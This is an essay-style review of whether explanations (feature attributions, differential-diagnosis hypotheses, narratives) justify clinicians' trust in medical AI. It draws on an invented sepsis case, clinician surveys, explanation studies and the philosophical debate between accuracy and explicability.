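# Trust and explanation in medical AI: whether hypotheses or narratives can win clinicians' justified trust

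## What clinicians are asked to trust, and what counts as an explanation

Medical AI systems use a patient's data to estimate something a clinician would otherwise have to judge, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, how likely the patient is to return to hospital, or which disease best fits the symptoms. Most current systems were trained on large collections of past cases rather than programmed with explicit rules. Even their developers often cannot tell why a particular patient got a particular result, so people call these systems black boxes. The clinician is still responsible for the patient and has to decide, often within minutes, whether to act on the output.

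For years researchers have attached explanations to the outputs of medical AI systems. Many of these explanations describe the computation in terms that suit an engineer better than a doctor. Some researchers therefore propose explaining outputs the way clinicians explain cases to one another, with a set of plausible hypotheses about the patient or a connected account of the case. They hope that clinicians would then trust the systems more, but whether clinicians would have better reason to trust them is a separate and harder question.

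### One alert, three explanations

Mrs Novak, an invented patient aged 71, is in hospital three days after a hip replacement. At six in the morning her temperature is 38.7 °C, her heart rate is 108 and she is breathing 24 times a minute. Her blood pressure is normal, at 128/74. A program that monitors the ward's electronic records puts her risk of sepsis at 72% and sends an alert to the doctor who has just come on duty. Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that it damages the body's organs. Delay in treating it can kill. Low blood pressure would convince most doctors that she has it, but that sign often appears late.

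Suppose first that the alert arrives with a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each input contributed to the output. SHAP, a widely used method, produces scores that add up to the difference between this patient's output and the program's average output. If the average is 8%, the method has 64 percentage points to share out:

| Input | Contribution to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Temperature 38.7 °C | +21 |
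| Breathing rate 24 | +18 |
| Blood culture order at 05:40 | +14 |
| Heart rate 108 | +12 |
| Three days since surgery | +9 |
| Blood pressure 128/74 | −10 |

(For an image, the counterpart is a saliency map, which highlights the regions that weighed most.)

Or the same alert might come with hypotheses:

- Pneumonia. For: fever, fast breathing, a new cough. Against: her oxygen level is still normal.
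- A urinary infection. For: she had a catheter for two days. Against: no symptoms, and a clear urine test yesterday.
- A blood clot in the lung. For: recent hip surgery, fast heart rate and breathing. Against: she takes a preventive blood thinner, and her fever is higher than a clot usually causes.

Or it might come with a short narrative:

> Mrs Novak vomited the night after her operation and probably inhaled some of it. She began to cough the next day. This morning she developed a fever and began breathing fast, which fits a pneumonia that is beginning to affect the rest of the body. Her blood pressure has not dropped so far, as is often the case at this stage.

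Doctors call the list of hypotheses a differential diagnosis: the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. The reasoning behind it is abduction, which means forming hypotheses that would explain an observation and choosing the most plausible to test. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the idea its modern form. Here, an abductive explanation presents hypotheses about the patient with the evidence for and against each. A variant called evaluative AI provides evidence on hypotheses the doctor proposes, without making recommendations.

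Computer scientists use a similar name, *formal* abductive explanation, for a smallest set of input features that guarantees a model's output whatever the other features are. Such a set contains no hypothesis about any disease. For Mrs Novak, it might be her temperature, her breathing rate and the culture order, if those three alone would trigger the alert.

A narrative explanation is connected prose that links findings, causes and time into an account of the case. Mrs Novak's narrative begins with the vomiting, which her list of hypotheses omits, and presents everything else as following from it. This makes the narrative easier to act on and easier to believe, though much of it depends on a claim that its opening sentence qualifies with "probably".

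### Why the alert fired, and what is wrong with the patient

The table explains why the program produced this output, while the hypotheses and the narrative explain what may be wrong with Mrs Novak. People call all of them "explanations", and much confusion in the debate comes from switching between these two meanings.

At 05:40 a colleague at the end of a night shift suspected an infection and ordered a blood culture, and the program added 14 points because of the order. This is useful to know because the alert partly reflects the colleague's suspicion, so a doctor who treats it as an independent second opinion counts the same worry twice. But the order is not part of Mrs Novak's illness. Even a perfect account of the program's arithmetic would not help the doctor tell whether she has pneumonia or a clot, which are treated differently.

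A narrative can also explain the patient's condition correctly without explaining the alert. Suppose an X-ray confirms the narrative in every detail, but the vomiting and cough appear only in the nurses' free-text notes, and the sepsis program uses only vital signs, dates and orders. A separate piece of software wrote the narrative afterwards from the notes. If the doctor concludes that the program identified what was wrong with the patient, they will trust the next alert more than this one justifies.

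The right kind of explanation depends on the decision. A doctor choosing between antibiotics and a scan for a clot needs an explanation of the patient's condition, but an explanation of the model's output is more helpful for deciding how much weight to give the alert. Sometimes one informs the other. If most of the score rested on a single odd temperature reading, the doctor would check the thermometer and might find that the patient had no fever.

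Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the system's output. Mrs Novak's narrative is highly plausible but not at all faithful as a report on the sepsis program. The attribution table is less persuasive at the bedside but probably closer to what the program did. This is uncertain because SHAP is also a post hoc method, which means it produces its explanation after the output, by a separate procedure. Neither property guarantees that an explanation is right about the patient, and a plausible but unfaithful story may still name the right disease.

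Large language models (LLMs), the AI models that produce text, can write both a diagnosis and the reasons for it in the same fluent prose. When an LLM writes those reasons as a series of steps that lead to one answer, they are called a chain-of-thought explanation. The steps may describe only the patient, but readers will naturally also take them as a record of how the model reached its answer.

### Trust and reliance

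In medicine, "trust" usually describes a relation between people. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) argues that the word should be kept for that relation, and that people can rely on an AI system such as the sepsis program but cannot trust it. The paper begins with two cases. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month, and he plans to burgle it while she is out. Brendan, whose chronic illness has become much more painful than usual, goes to Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will find some way to help. Both men rely on someone, but it seems wrong to say that Stan trusts Jane.

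Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance in several ways. For Russell Hardin, trusting people means believing that they take your interests into account because those interests are yours. Annette Baier says that trust depends on the other person's good will rather than their dependable habits, and Karen Jones adds the expectation that this person will be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. Philip Nickel and Krist Vaesen argue that you rely on people when you predict what they will do, but trust them when you judge that they ought to do it.

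In Hatherley's view, a sepsis program fails all of these tests. It has no motives, so it has no good will, and it cannot bear an obligation. If a wrong diagnosis leads to an avoidable death, people look to blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and it would be odd to blame the software. Hatherley compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise, and would call the goal "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

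Hatherley argues that if AI systems come to outperform doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have a duty to defer to them, or at least to align their own judgements with the systems' output. Authority over the patient's care would then pass from a person the patient can trust to a system the patient can only rely on.

*Not someone, but something* (Beger, 2025), an opinion paper, suggests a reply. It accepts most of the premises: AI does not care, cannot recognise that anyone is vulnerable, and delegating to it is "a bet without reciprocity". But it argues that a different sort of trust is still appropriate, one that rests on design, testing and oversight, and on people who will answer for errors. This means trusting the whole arrangement around the software more than the software itself.

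This does not quite answer Hatherley's argument, which expressly sets aside trust in institutions and deals only with trust between persons, but it seems closer to the position of a doctor on a ward. Mrs Novak's doctor needs to know how often the program is right about patients like her and who is responsible when it is wrong, and can do without goodwill from the program. Hatherley's point still matters for explanations, because a narrative in the voice of a thoughtful colleague may lead clinicians to give the program a kind of trust that only a colleague can deserve.

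Most researchers who study clinicians' trust in AI use a less demanding definition of trust than Hatherley does. They mean a clinician's attitude towards a system, which they usually measure by asking the clinician. Reliance is what the clinician does with the system's advice, which can be seen in their decisions. Trust and reliance don't always go together. A doctor may distrust the sepsis program and still give antibiotics at every alert, for fear of a lawsuit.

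### The trust gap

The trust gap is the difference between how much clinicians trust an AI system and how much its performance warrants. Clinicians can trust a system too little or too much. Suppose the program's 72% risk score is accurate, so about seven of every ten patients with that score develop sepsis. A doctor who dismisses all ten alerts because the blood pressures look fine trusts the program too little, and seven patients lose hours of treatment. Another doctor trusts it too much and starts antibiotics each time without looking for other causes. Three patients then get drugs for an infection they may not have, and one of them may have a clot in the lung.

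Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and automation bias is the tendency to do so because the advice came from a machine. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on human error behind these ideas. It also describes the opposite tendency, in which people who see an algorithm make a mistake may abandon it even when it outperforms them. An explanation that simply raises trust will therefore help doctors who are too dismissive and harm those who are too credulous, and the same doctor may be either on different days.

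### How many clinicians use AI, and how far they trust it

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. In the resulting report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% had at least one use for AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives 81% because it adds the 9% who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. Sparrow and Hatherley wrote in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2019) that AI for diagnosis had produced more excitement than clinical use, but that is now out of date.

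Much of this use is for paperwork or background reading. In the AMA survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 30% used it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, but only 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

In October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published a study of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of about 270 million queries, or more than 37 million. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) recounts that questions outside the clinician's own field made up between 35% and 88% of the total, depending on the specialty. The highest share was among emergency doctors,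 which is less alarming than it sounds because their work crosses every field. Clinicians have most to gain from help on questions outside their field, but are also least equipped to notice a wrong answer. The study measured use and did not assess whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

Adoption looks slower elsewhere. A worldwide survey by the publisher Elsevier, *Clinician of the Future 2026*, found that 49% of clinicians used AI for work. The *Clinician of the Future* overview breaks this down into 57% of doctors and 41% of nurses. About one in four British general practitioners used generative AI in 2025, according to a survey that Stoiacovici and colleagues cite, and 95% of those users had received no professional training in it.

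Surveys of clinicians' trust in AI give very different results. In epocrates' *Survey* (2026) of 519 clinicians, 82% cited lack of trust as a problem, as did 89% of those who actively used AI. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), a study of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia, 82% trusted AI recommendations, most of them strongly. Differences in country, sample and question probably explain part of the gap, since a doctor can regard distrust as a problem for medical AI in general and still trust the tool they use. In Elsevier's survey, 42% of nurses called AI tools trustworthy today.

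Clinicians seem to worry more about errors and over-reliance than about opacity, though the evidence is limited. In *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*, Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues (2026) found that 75.5% of US respondents worried about errors in decisions, 51.3% about over-reliance and 45.7% about a lack of transparency. Only 335 of the 22,918 people invited responded, so the percentages describe an unusually interested group.

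How clinicians use the output is more telling, though this evidence is also mostly self-reported. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% said they verify AI outputs; the company sells a reference service that clinicians use for such checks. Stoiacovici and colleagues asked more detailed questions of 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI at least weekly to draft clinical documents. These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of the drafts line by line. Almost two thirds had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety if it had entered the record. Users with higher trust tended to check less (a modest correlation of −0.31). The survey covers only one hospital, and it cannot show whether trust makes people careless or whether good experience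 with a tool makes checking seem unnecessary. Worry about factual errors was about as common among regular users (73%) as among other staff (77%).

That hospital may well have both over-use and under-use, with some staff filing unread drafts while others avoid a tool that would save them time. But a survey of attitudes and habits covers only half of the trust gap. The other half is how well the tools perform on the work clinicians give them, and evidence on that has been thin. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, point out that evaluators have tested these tools largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions. Their blinded evaluation used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence.

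## The view that clinicians need reasons before they rely on AI

Evaluations of that kind measure how often a tool answers well. Many clinicians and philosophers think that before acting on an answer, a doctor also needs to know the reasons for it in the particular patient. The doctor will have to defend the decision afterwards, and cannot tell from a good average record when the tool is about to fail.

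### The argument from responsibility

Suppose Mrs Novak's doctor starts antibiotics because an AI program put her risk of sepsis at 72%, and the real cause of her illness turns out to be a clot in her lung. Her family asks why nobody looked for one. The doctor could truthfully cite the 72% risk, but that answer would be inadequate, and a senior colleague would not accept it at the morning handover either. Her family and the colleague can question the doctor but not the program, so the doctor needs reasons that other people can examine.

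The argument also concerns error, because a doctor cannot tell from even an accurate score whether Mrs Novak's alert is false. Reasons might help, since a doctor who knows about the blood culture order can discount this alert and still follow others. Without that information, the doctor can only compare the score with their own examination, which the program was supposed to supplement.

Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, review the philosophical debate over whether clinicians need reasons before they rely on AI. Alex John London holds that medicine often works well without knowing why a treatment works, so accuracy should come before explanation. Christian Herzog replied in 2022 that accuracy alone cannot ground trust. Mattioli and Pelillo report that he also asks for justification, transparency and accountability, both from the software and from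 the people and institutions around it.

Florian Boge and Axel Mosig set a stricter standard in 2025. They want explanations of medical AI to make testable, falsifiable claims about causes, as scientific explanations do.

Mrs Novak's attribution table does not meet this standard. No examination of her could refute it, and it does not help anyone decide what to change, since cancelling the culture order would not improve her health. The claim that she has pneumonia, by contrast, leads the doctor to expect certain findings on a chest X-ray and an improvement on antibiotics. If neither appears, the clot becomes more likely.

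This view emphasizes causes because doctors want to change the course of a disease, and knowing that two things tend to occur together does not tell them which one to treat. Mattioli and Pelillo draw on the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who require two kinds of evidence for a causal claim: statistics showing that the effect depends on the cause, and a mechanism that could connect them. Both kinds of evidence could support the explanation that Mrs Novak developed pneumonia because she inhaled vomit. Stomach contents can injure and infect the lungs, and patients who inhale them get pneumonia more often. A program that has only learned patterns from past records can provide at most the statistical evidence.

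Mattioli and Pelillo also object that a heatmap on a mammogram shows the doctor which region influenced the model but not why that region suggests cancer. They prefer a pneumonia detector that shows the patient's chest X-ray altered just enough to change the diagnosis. This seems more useful, because the doctor can see what would have changed the model's diagnosis. But if the altered image lacks a tube that was visible in the original, the doctor learns that the tube affected the model's diagnosis, which is important to know but explains nothing about pneumonia.

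The argument from responsibility may require more than one explanation. The doctor needs reasons about Mrs Novak to justify the antibiotics to her family, and a faithful account of the program to notice that an alert is unreliable. Mattioli and Pelillo partly accept this. They say that a feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying a treatment requires a mechanism or an account of what would have changed the result. They also warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can produce misplaced confidence.

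Their paper is conceptual, and they ask for experiments on whether explanations improve clinicians' trust or distort it. Their argument about error depends on the results. If giving clinicians reasons does not help them catch more bad advice, it may still help them defend their decisions but will not improve those decisions.

### The demand for reasons in law

In the United States, the legal test for whether software counts as a medical device includes a demand for reasons. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to clinicians is exempt from regulation as a device only if it meets several conditions. One is that its makers intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption.

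The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explained how it applies the test in guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The FDA looks for a plain-language account of what the software is for, what data it uses, how its logic works and how its developers tested it. The 2022 guidance treated alerts for emergencies such as sepsis as devices, partly because clinicians responding to an emergency have no time to review such an account.

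Software that fails the test can still be used legally, but it is regulated as a device, and the FDA can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective. American law therefore does not require software to give reasons, but software that gives them can avoid some of the FDA's scrutiny.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside certification. Makers must design these systems so that a hospital can interpret the output and use it properly. The people who oversee them must be able to understand their limits, watch for automation bias and override them. Patients have a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions, but only for listed uses, which include emergency triage and leave out many medical devices. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) write in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*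 that the Act will require any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning, but the Act's text does not go that far.

Under the Act as adopted, the duties start in August 2026 for listed uses such as triage and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text shows which dates apply.

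### What clinicians say they want

Doctors wanted reasons for a computer's advice long before modern black-box models existed. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe developed MYCIN, a program that advised on bacterial infections by applying hundreds of if-then rules. A doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information and see the rule it was using. In 1981 Randy Teach and Shortliffe published a survey of physicians' attitudes to computer consultation. Physicians most wanted such a program to be able to explain its advice. MYCIN could do this fairly easily because the rules it displayed were the ones it used, whereas a modern neural network has no comparable list of rules to display.

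Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, in fields from general practice to surgery. The interviewees raised concerns about taking responsibility for decisions even when they had enough trust in the AI.

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) reported a similar view among 16 staff who care for people with HIV in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The researchers showed them a mock-up of a program that estimates the risk that treatment will stop controlling the virus. The mock-up included three hypothetical patients, each with a risk level and a chart of the features behind such a prediction. Participants felt they could not justify acting on a prediction without knowing how the system had calculated it.

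The clinicians also wanted the AI to give reasons they already used. They looked first for the amount of virus in the blood and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Many thought that housing, money and family support should count too. Some of their requests were for very basic details, such as the date of each visit or the year someone recorded a patient's drug use.

Several participants planned to use the explanation to choose what to do. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from lack of transport, they would address that first. Boge and Mosig's demand for causes matters in practice here, because a chart of feature weights shows what moved the prediction but not what would happen if somebody arranged transport. Lack of transport may well cause missed treatment, but the clinician knows that from experience rather than from the chart.

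Others had little interest in the weights. One participant would open an explanation if the program rated a patient high-risk and they felt the risk was moderate or low, but probably would not if the two matched. Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians want more transparency when they disagree with the system, although their main example is this one participant. Reading explanations only after a disagreement is a sensible way to save time in a busy clinic, but it means clinicians will not read the explanation when they and the system make the same mistake.

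In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists who screen applicants for online therapy. The psychologists tried a program that uses questionnaire answers to predict which of four treatments suits a patient and shows the evidence for and against each. One psychologist, in Denmark, trusted the program more after some practice because its predictions matched the psychologist's own judgment, but then added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well".

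Explanations did sometimes help these psychologists see what they had missed. One invented patient feared bridges and heights, but all his questionnaire scores were low, and several psychologists found him hard to classify. The program recommended treatment for a specific phobia, mainly because he had answered "yes" when asked whether he had one. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer. The explanation helped because it pointed them to a fact in the record that they could check.

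The five participants were less sure of the program when its explanation offered only an association. Some personal details raised or lowered a prediction for no reason they could see, and one psychologist said the program "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". They also wanted evidence that the program had performed well in tests, and they wanted the patients' own written words, which it did not use. They were willing to let it send clear cases on to an interview, but one saw an ethical problem in letting it turn anyone away. Because the study had only five participants, all from one clinic, it is better evidence of what such objections look like than of how common they are.

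Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. Their example, much like Mrs Novak's alert, was a program that predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will deteriorate. Four of the 14 said that a plausible explanation could either reinforce their view or challenge it, and one senior doctor said that it would oblige them to think again. Doctors should think again when given a good reason, but a convincing falsehood would have the same effect because they respond to how convincing the reason is.

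The researchers also showed participants two explanations of the same alert, from two methods that disagreed. For one patient, the first method gave the most weight to the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the second left it out of its top three factors. The disagreement did not trouble participants much. They said that they would examine the patient anyway, and that different evidence can lead to the same conclusion. Six said that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

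This finding seems to count against the view that clinicians need reasons, but only weakly, because both scenarios used correct predictions, and a bad explanation of a correct alert does little damage. A doctor on a ward does not know whether the alert is correct, which is why they might want an explanation. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians become familiar with a tool. That may be right, but it is a prediction, because 11 of the participants had used decision-support tools, none of them driven by AI, and the other three worked with paper charts.

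Clinicians do not agree on what a good explanation looks like. Bergomi and colleagues asked ten hospital doctors in Pavia, Italy, to judge predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, each explained by three methods. The doctors preferred SHAP because it was simple. Some of the Dutch clinicians studied by Röber and colleagues distrusted scores like SHAP's because a few numbers seemed too simple to be believable.

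The Pavia study also shows that a preference can reveal very little. Half of the predictions were wrong, and the doctors knew that some were. They still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, so even if they accepted every correct one, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, and some of those decisions were surely debatable. The doctors also saw all the correct predictions first, which may have made them less careful. Every case came with explanations, so the study can't show whether the doctors would have done better without them.

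### Whether explanations raise trust

In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) searched for studies that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians. By March 2023, only ten met their criteria.

| Effect of explanations on trust | Studies |
|---|---|
| Increased trust | 5 |
| No significant effect | 3 |
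| Increased or decreased it, depending on the explanation | 2 |

(Elsewhere in the review, they describe one of the three studies without a significant effect as inconclusive.)

The count favours explanations, but it gives every study the same weight. One of the five positive studies did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust. Another, the largest of the ten, asked 295 physicians in Taiwan for their opinions and found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust them. The studies that found no effect range from one with two physicians to an experiment with 223, who looked at X-rays with and without marks showing what the advice was based on. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies.

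In the X-ray experiment, correct explanations helped doctors who were not radiologists diagnose more accurately but had little or no effect on trust. In a study of chemotherapy prescriptions, by contrast, clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot the incorrect ones. A designer who aimed only to raise trust would choose the second result, although the first is better for patients. None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust was appropriate.

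The most detailed evidence comes from skin cancer. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms. Fourteen dermatologists first labelled 3,611 images with the features that had led to each diagnosis, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. The system learned to detect these features, and it diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two that indicate it. It then names the features and outlines them on the image. Because the diagnosis depends on these features, the explanation is more likely to reflect how the system reached it than a narrative written afterwards.

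The researchers then tested the system on 116 clinicians, who diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases: alone, then with the system's diagnoses, then with both the diagnoses and the explanations. Compared with diagnoses alone, explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the system by 17.52% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25%. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they first received the system's diagnoses, but only to 73.2% when explanations were added, a further gain that could easily be due to chance.

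Explanations raised clinicians' trust, but there is no clear sign that this trust was better placed. Clinicians agreed with the system slightly more often when it gave explanations, in 79.5% of cases compared with 77.1%. When the system was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. That second increase was not statistically significant, so it does not prove that the explanations did harm, but there is no sign that they helped clinicians resist bad advice. Trust also did not vary with the system's confidence. In the last phase, which displayed that confidence, average trust was 6.95 when confidence was high and 6.96 when it was not.

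Chanda and colleagues found almost no relation between clinicians' trust in the system and how closely the features it named matched those the clinician had chosen alone. If clinicians trusted the system because it reasoned as they do, trust should have risen with this overlap. In cases where both had reached the same diagnosis, the correlation was 0.087, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust, measured by rank. Agreement on the diagnosis seemed to matter far more: trust averaged 7.55 when the clinician agreed with the system and 4.8 when they did not. Two clinicians looking at the same image overlapped in their chosen features about as little as a clinician and the system did (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 would be a complete match), so dermatologists may not share a single way of reasoning that a machine could copy.

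Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) got a better result for accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They improved the system and showed only the explanation it was most confident about, where the earlier version had listed them all. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with plain diagnoses to 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant gain. Each dermatologist saw 16 images, so the average gain was less than half an image. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 whose eye movements the researchers recorded with a dedicated device, the gain was 2.3 points and not significant. As in the earlier study, everyone saw the same images first without explanations and then with them, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

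The eye tracking fits what the HIV clinician said about opening explanations only after a disagreement. With explanations on the screen, the dermatologists' eyes came to rest an average of 22.7 times per case when they disagreed with the system and 16.7 times when they agreed. But the gap was nearly as wide without explanations (19.6 against 14.2), so disagreement seems to make doctors look harder at everything. This experiment found a gain in accuracy, but the dermatologists did not rate their trust. The study that found a clear rise in trust found no clear gain in accuracy.

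## The view that tested performance and clear responsibility are enough

If explanations can raise trust without making diagnoses much more accurate, clinicians may be asking for the wrong thing. Some philosophers hold that a doctor needs good evidence that a system works and a clear answer about who is responsible when it fails, but not the reasons behind each output. On this view, Mrs Novak's doctor should find out how often alerts like hers have been right on wards like this one.

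### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London gave this view its best-known defence in 2019. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers and found that London had become the figurehead of one side of the debate. Luciano Floridi, who wants explicability added to the basic principles of medical ethics, is the figurehead of the other. Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus and no movement towards one over the years.

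London begins with why people expect experts to give reasons. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a beam of a certain thickness, because engineers have almost complete knowledge of the loads, the materials and the laws that connect them. Doctors seldom know a disease that well. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although how it works is still uncertain. London thinks such treatments are justified because experience and testing show that they help.

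Doctors' theories have sometimes misled them. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers once gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it, but stopped the trial early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than people given a placebo. In both cases, doctors could have given patients a clear and sensible explanation of the treatment.

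London adds that doctors' judgement is not very transparent either. Experienced doctors adjust treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses using patterns they may be unable to put into words, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be their actual reasons. A program's accuracy is at least easy to measure. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because choosing a less accurate system for its simplicity harms patients if it misses more disease.

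Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply to this charge in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*. They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one, since an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. But this argument is about what doctors will accept, and they might accept the black box if they had better evidence about it.

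It is also unclear how often anyone has to choose between accuracy and interpretability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that black boxes are necessarily more accurate than interpretable models. Blackman and Veerapen reply that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. That is true, but a hospital chooses among existing models, and the most accurate of those may well be interpretable.

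London asks for more than accuracy on test data. In London's view, regulators should limit each system to the tasks on which it has proved reliable, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Researchers should also compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. Critics sometimes treat this position as a claim that a good accuracy score is enough. One rebuttal in the review, made after London had set out these requirements, is that technical accuracy does not guarantee better outcomes for patients, because people respond to an algorithm's advice differently from their own judgement.

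Few systems have met that standard. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, of which only 22 had been tested in a randomised controlled trial. London's argument therefore supports relying on far fewer of today's systems than it is generally thought to.

### Justified belief without transparency

London says that tested accuracy matters most but says less about why it entitles a doctor to believe one particular output that nobody can retrace. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer an answer called computational reliabilism. Suppose a hospital uses a black-box program, "dose-AI", to calculate doses of chemotherapy. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does:

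- Verification and validation: developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result reflects something real or an artefact of the model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful use of the methods behind the program.
- The judgement of experts, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine.

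Durán and Jongsma also doubt that transparency could do this. A method that explains a black box is usually another algorithm, and a doctor who cannot inspect the first algorithm cannot inspect the second either. This is a good point, but it does not rule explanations out, because researchers can test an explanation method just as they can test a diagnostic program. Durán and Jongsma later propose transparency as a further sign of reliability and even call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that their account does not require it.

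A doctor who is justified in believing an algorithm must still decide what to do. In one example, an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm but disagree about which risk is worse, and more information about the algorithm would not settle that disagreement.

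Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two views of when a clinician is justified in using a black-box output. The Explanation View requires that the clinician be offered an explanation that lets them understand why the system produced the output. Under the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices. The views conflict when a system has passed those standards but its outputs come without explanations.

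Holm sides with the Explanation View, but mainly for decisions that doctor and patient make together. In an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, a black-box system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts as the first choice. Her doctor can tell her the side effects and the system's accuracy, but not why this operation should work better for her than the alternatives. Holm thinks the patient needs to know why to weigh the operation against her values. Holm accepts that validation alone may be enough for other decisions.

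Blackman and Veerapen reply that informed consent has never depended on knowing mechanisms. Doctors often diagnose an illness as "idiopathic", meaning that its cause is unknown, and patients still consent to treatment. Blackman and Veerapen also argue that a doctor who has other grounds for recommending the operation can explain those, while a doctor who has none could not judge the system's explanation anyway.

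The second half of this dilemma is too hasty, because people can often check a reason they would not have found alone, as the psychologists did when a program flagged an applicant's "yes" to a question about phobias. But the first half seems right about the woman with breast cancer. She needs to know how long women like her live after each operation and what their lives are like, and she can learn that from evidence from patients even if nobody can explain the ranking.

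*“Just” accuracy?* raises a harder case for London's view. When an AI system helps to ration scarce resources such as intensive care beds, a patient who is refused one may reasonably ask why and want to contest the decision. "The system is usually right" is a poor answer, even if true, because the patient is asking whether the process was fair.

### From tested averages to one patient

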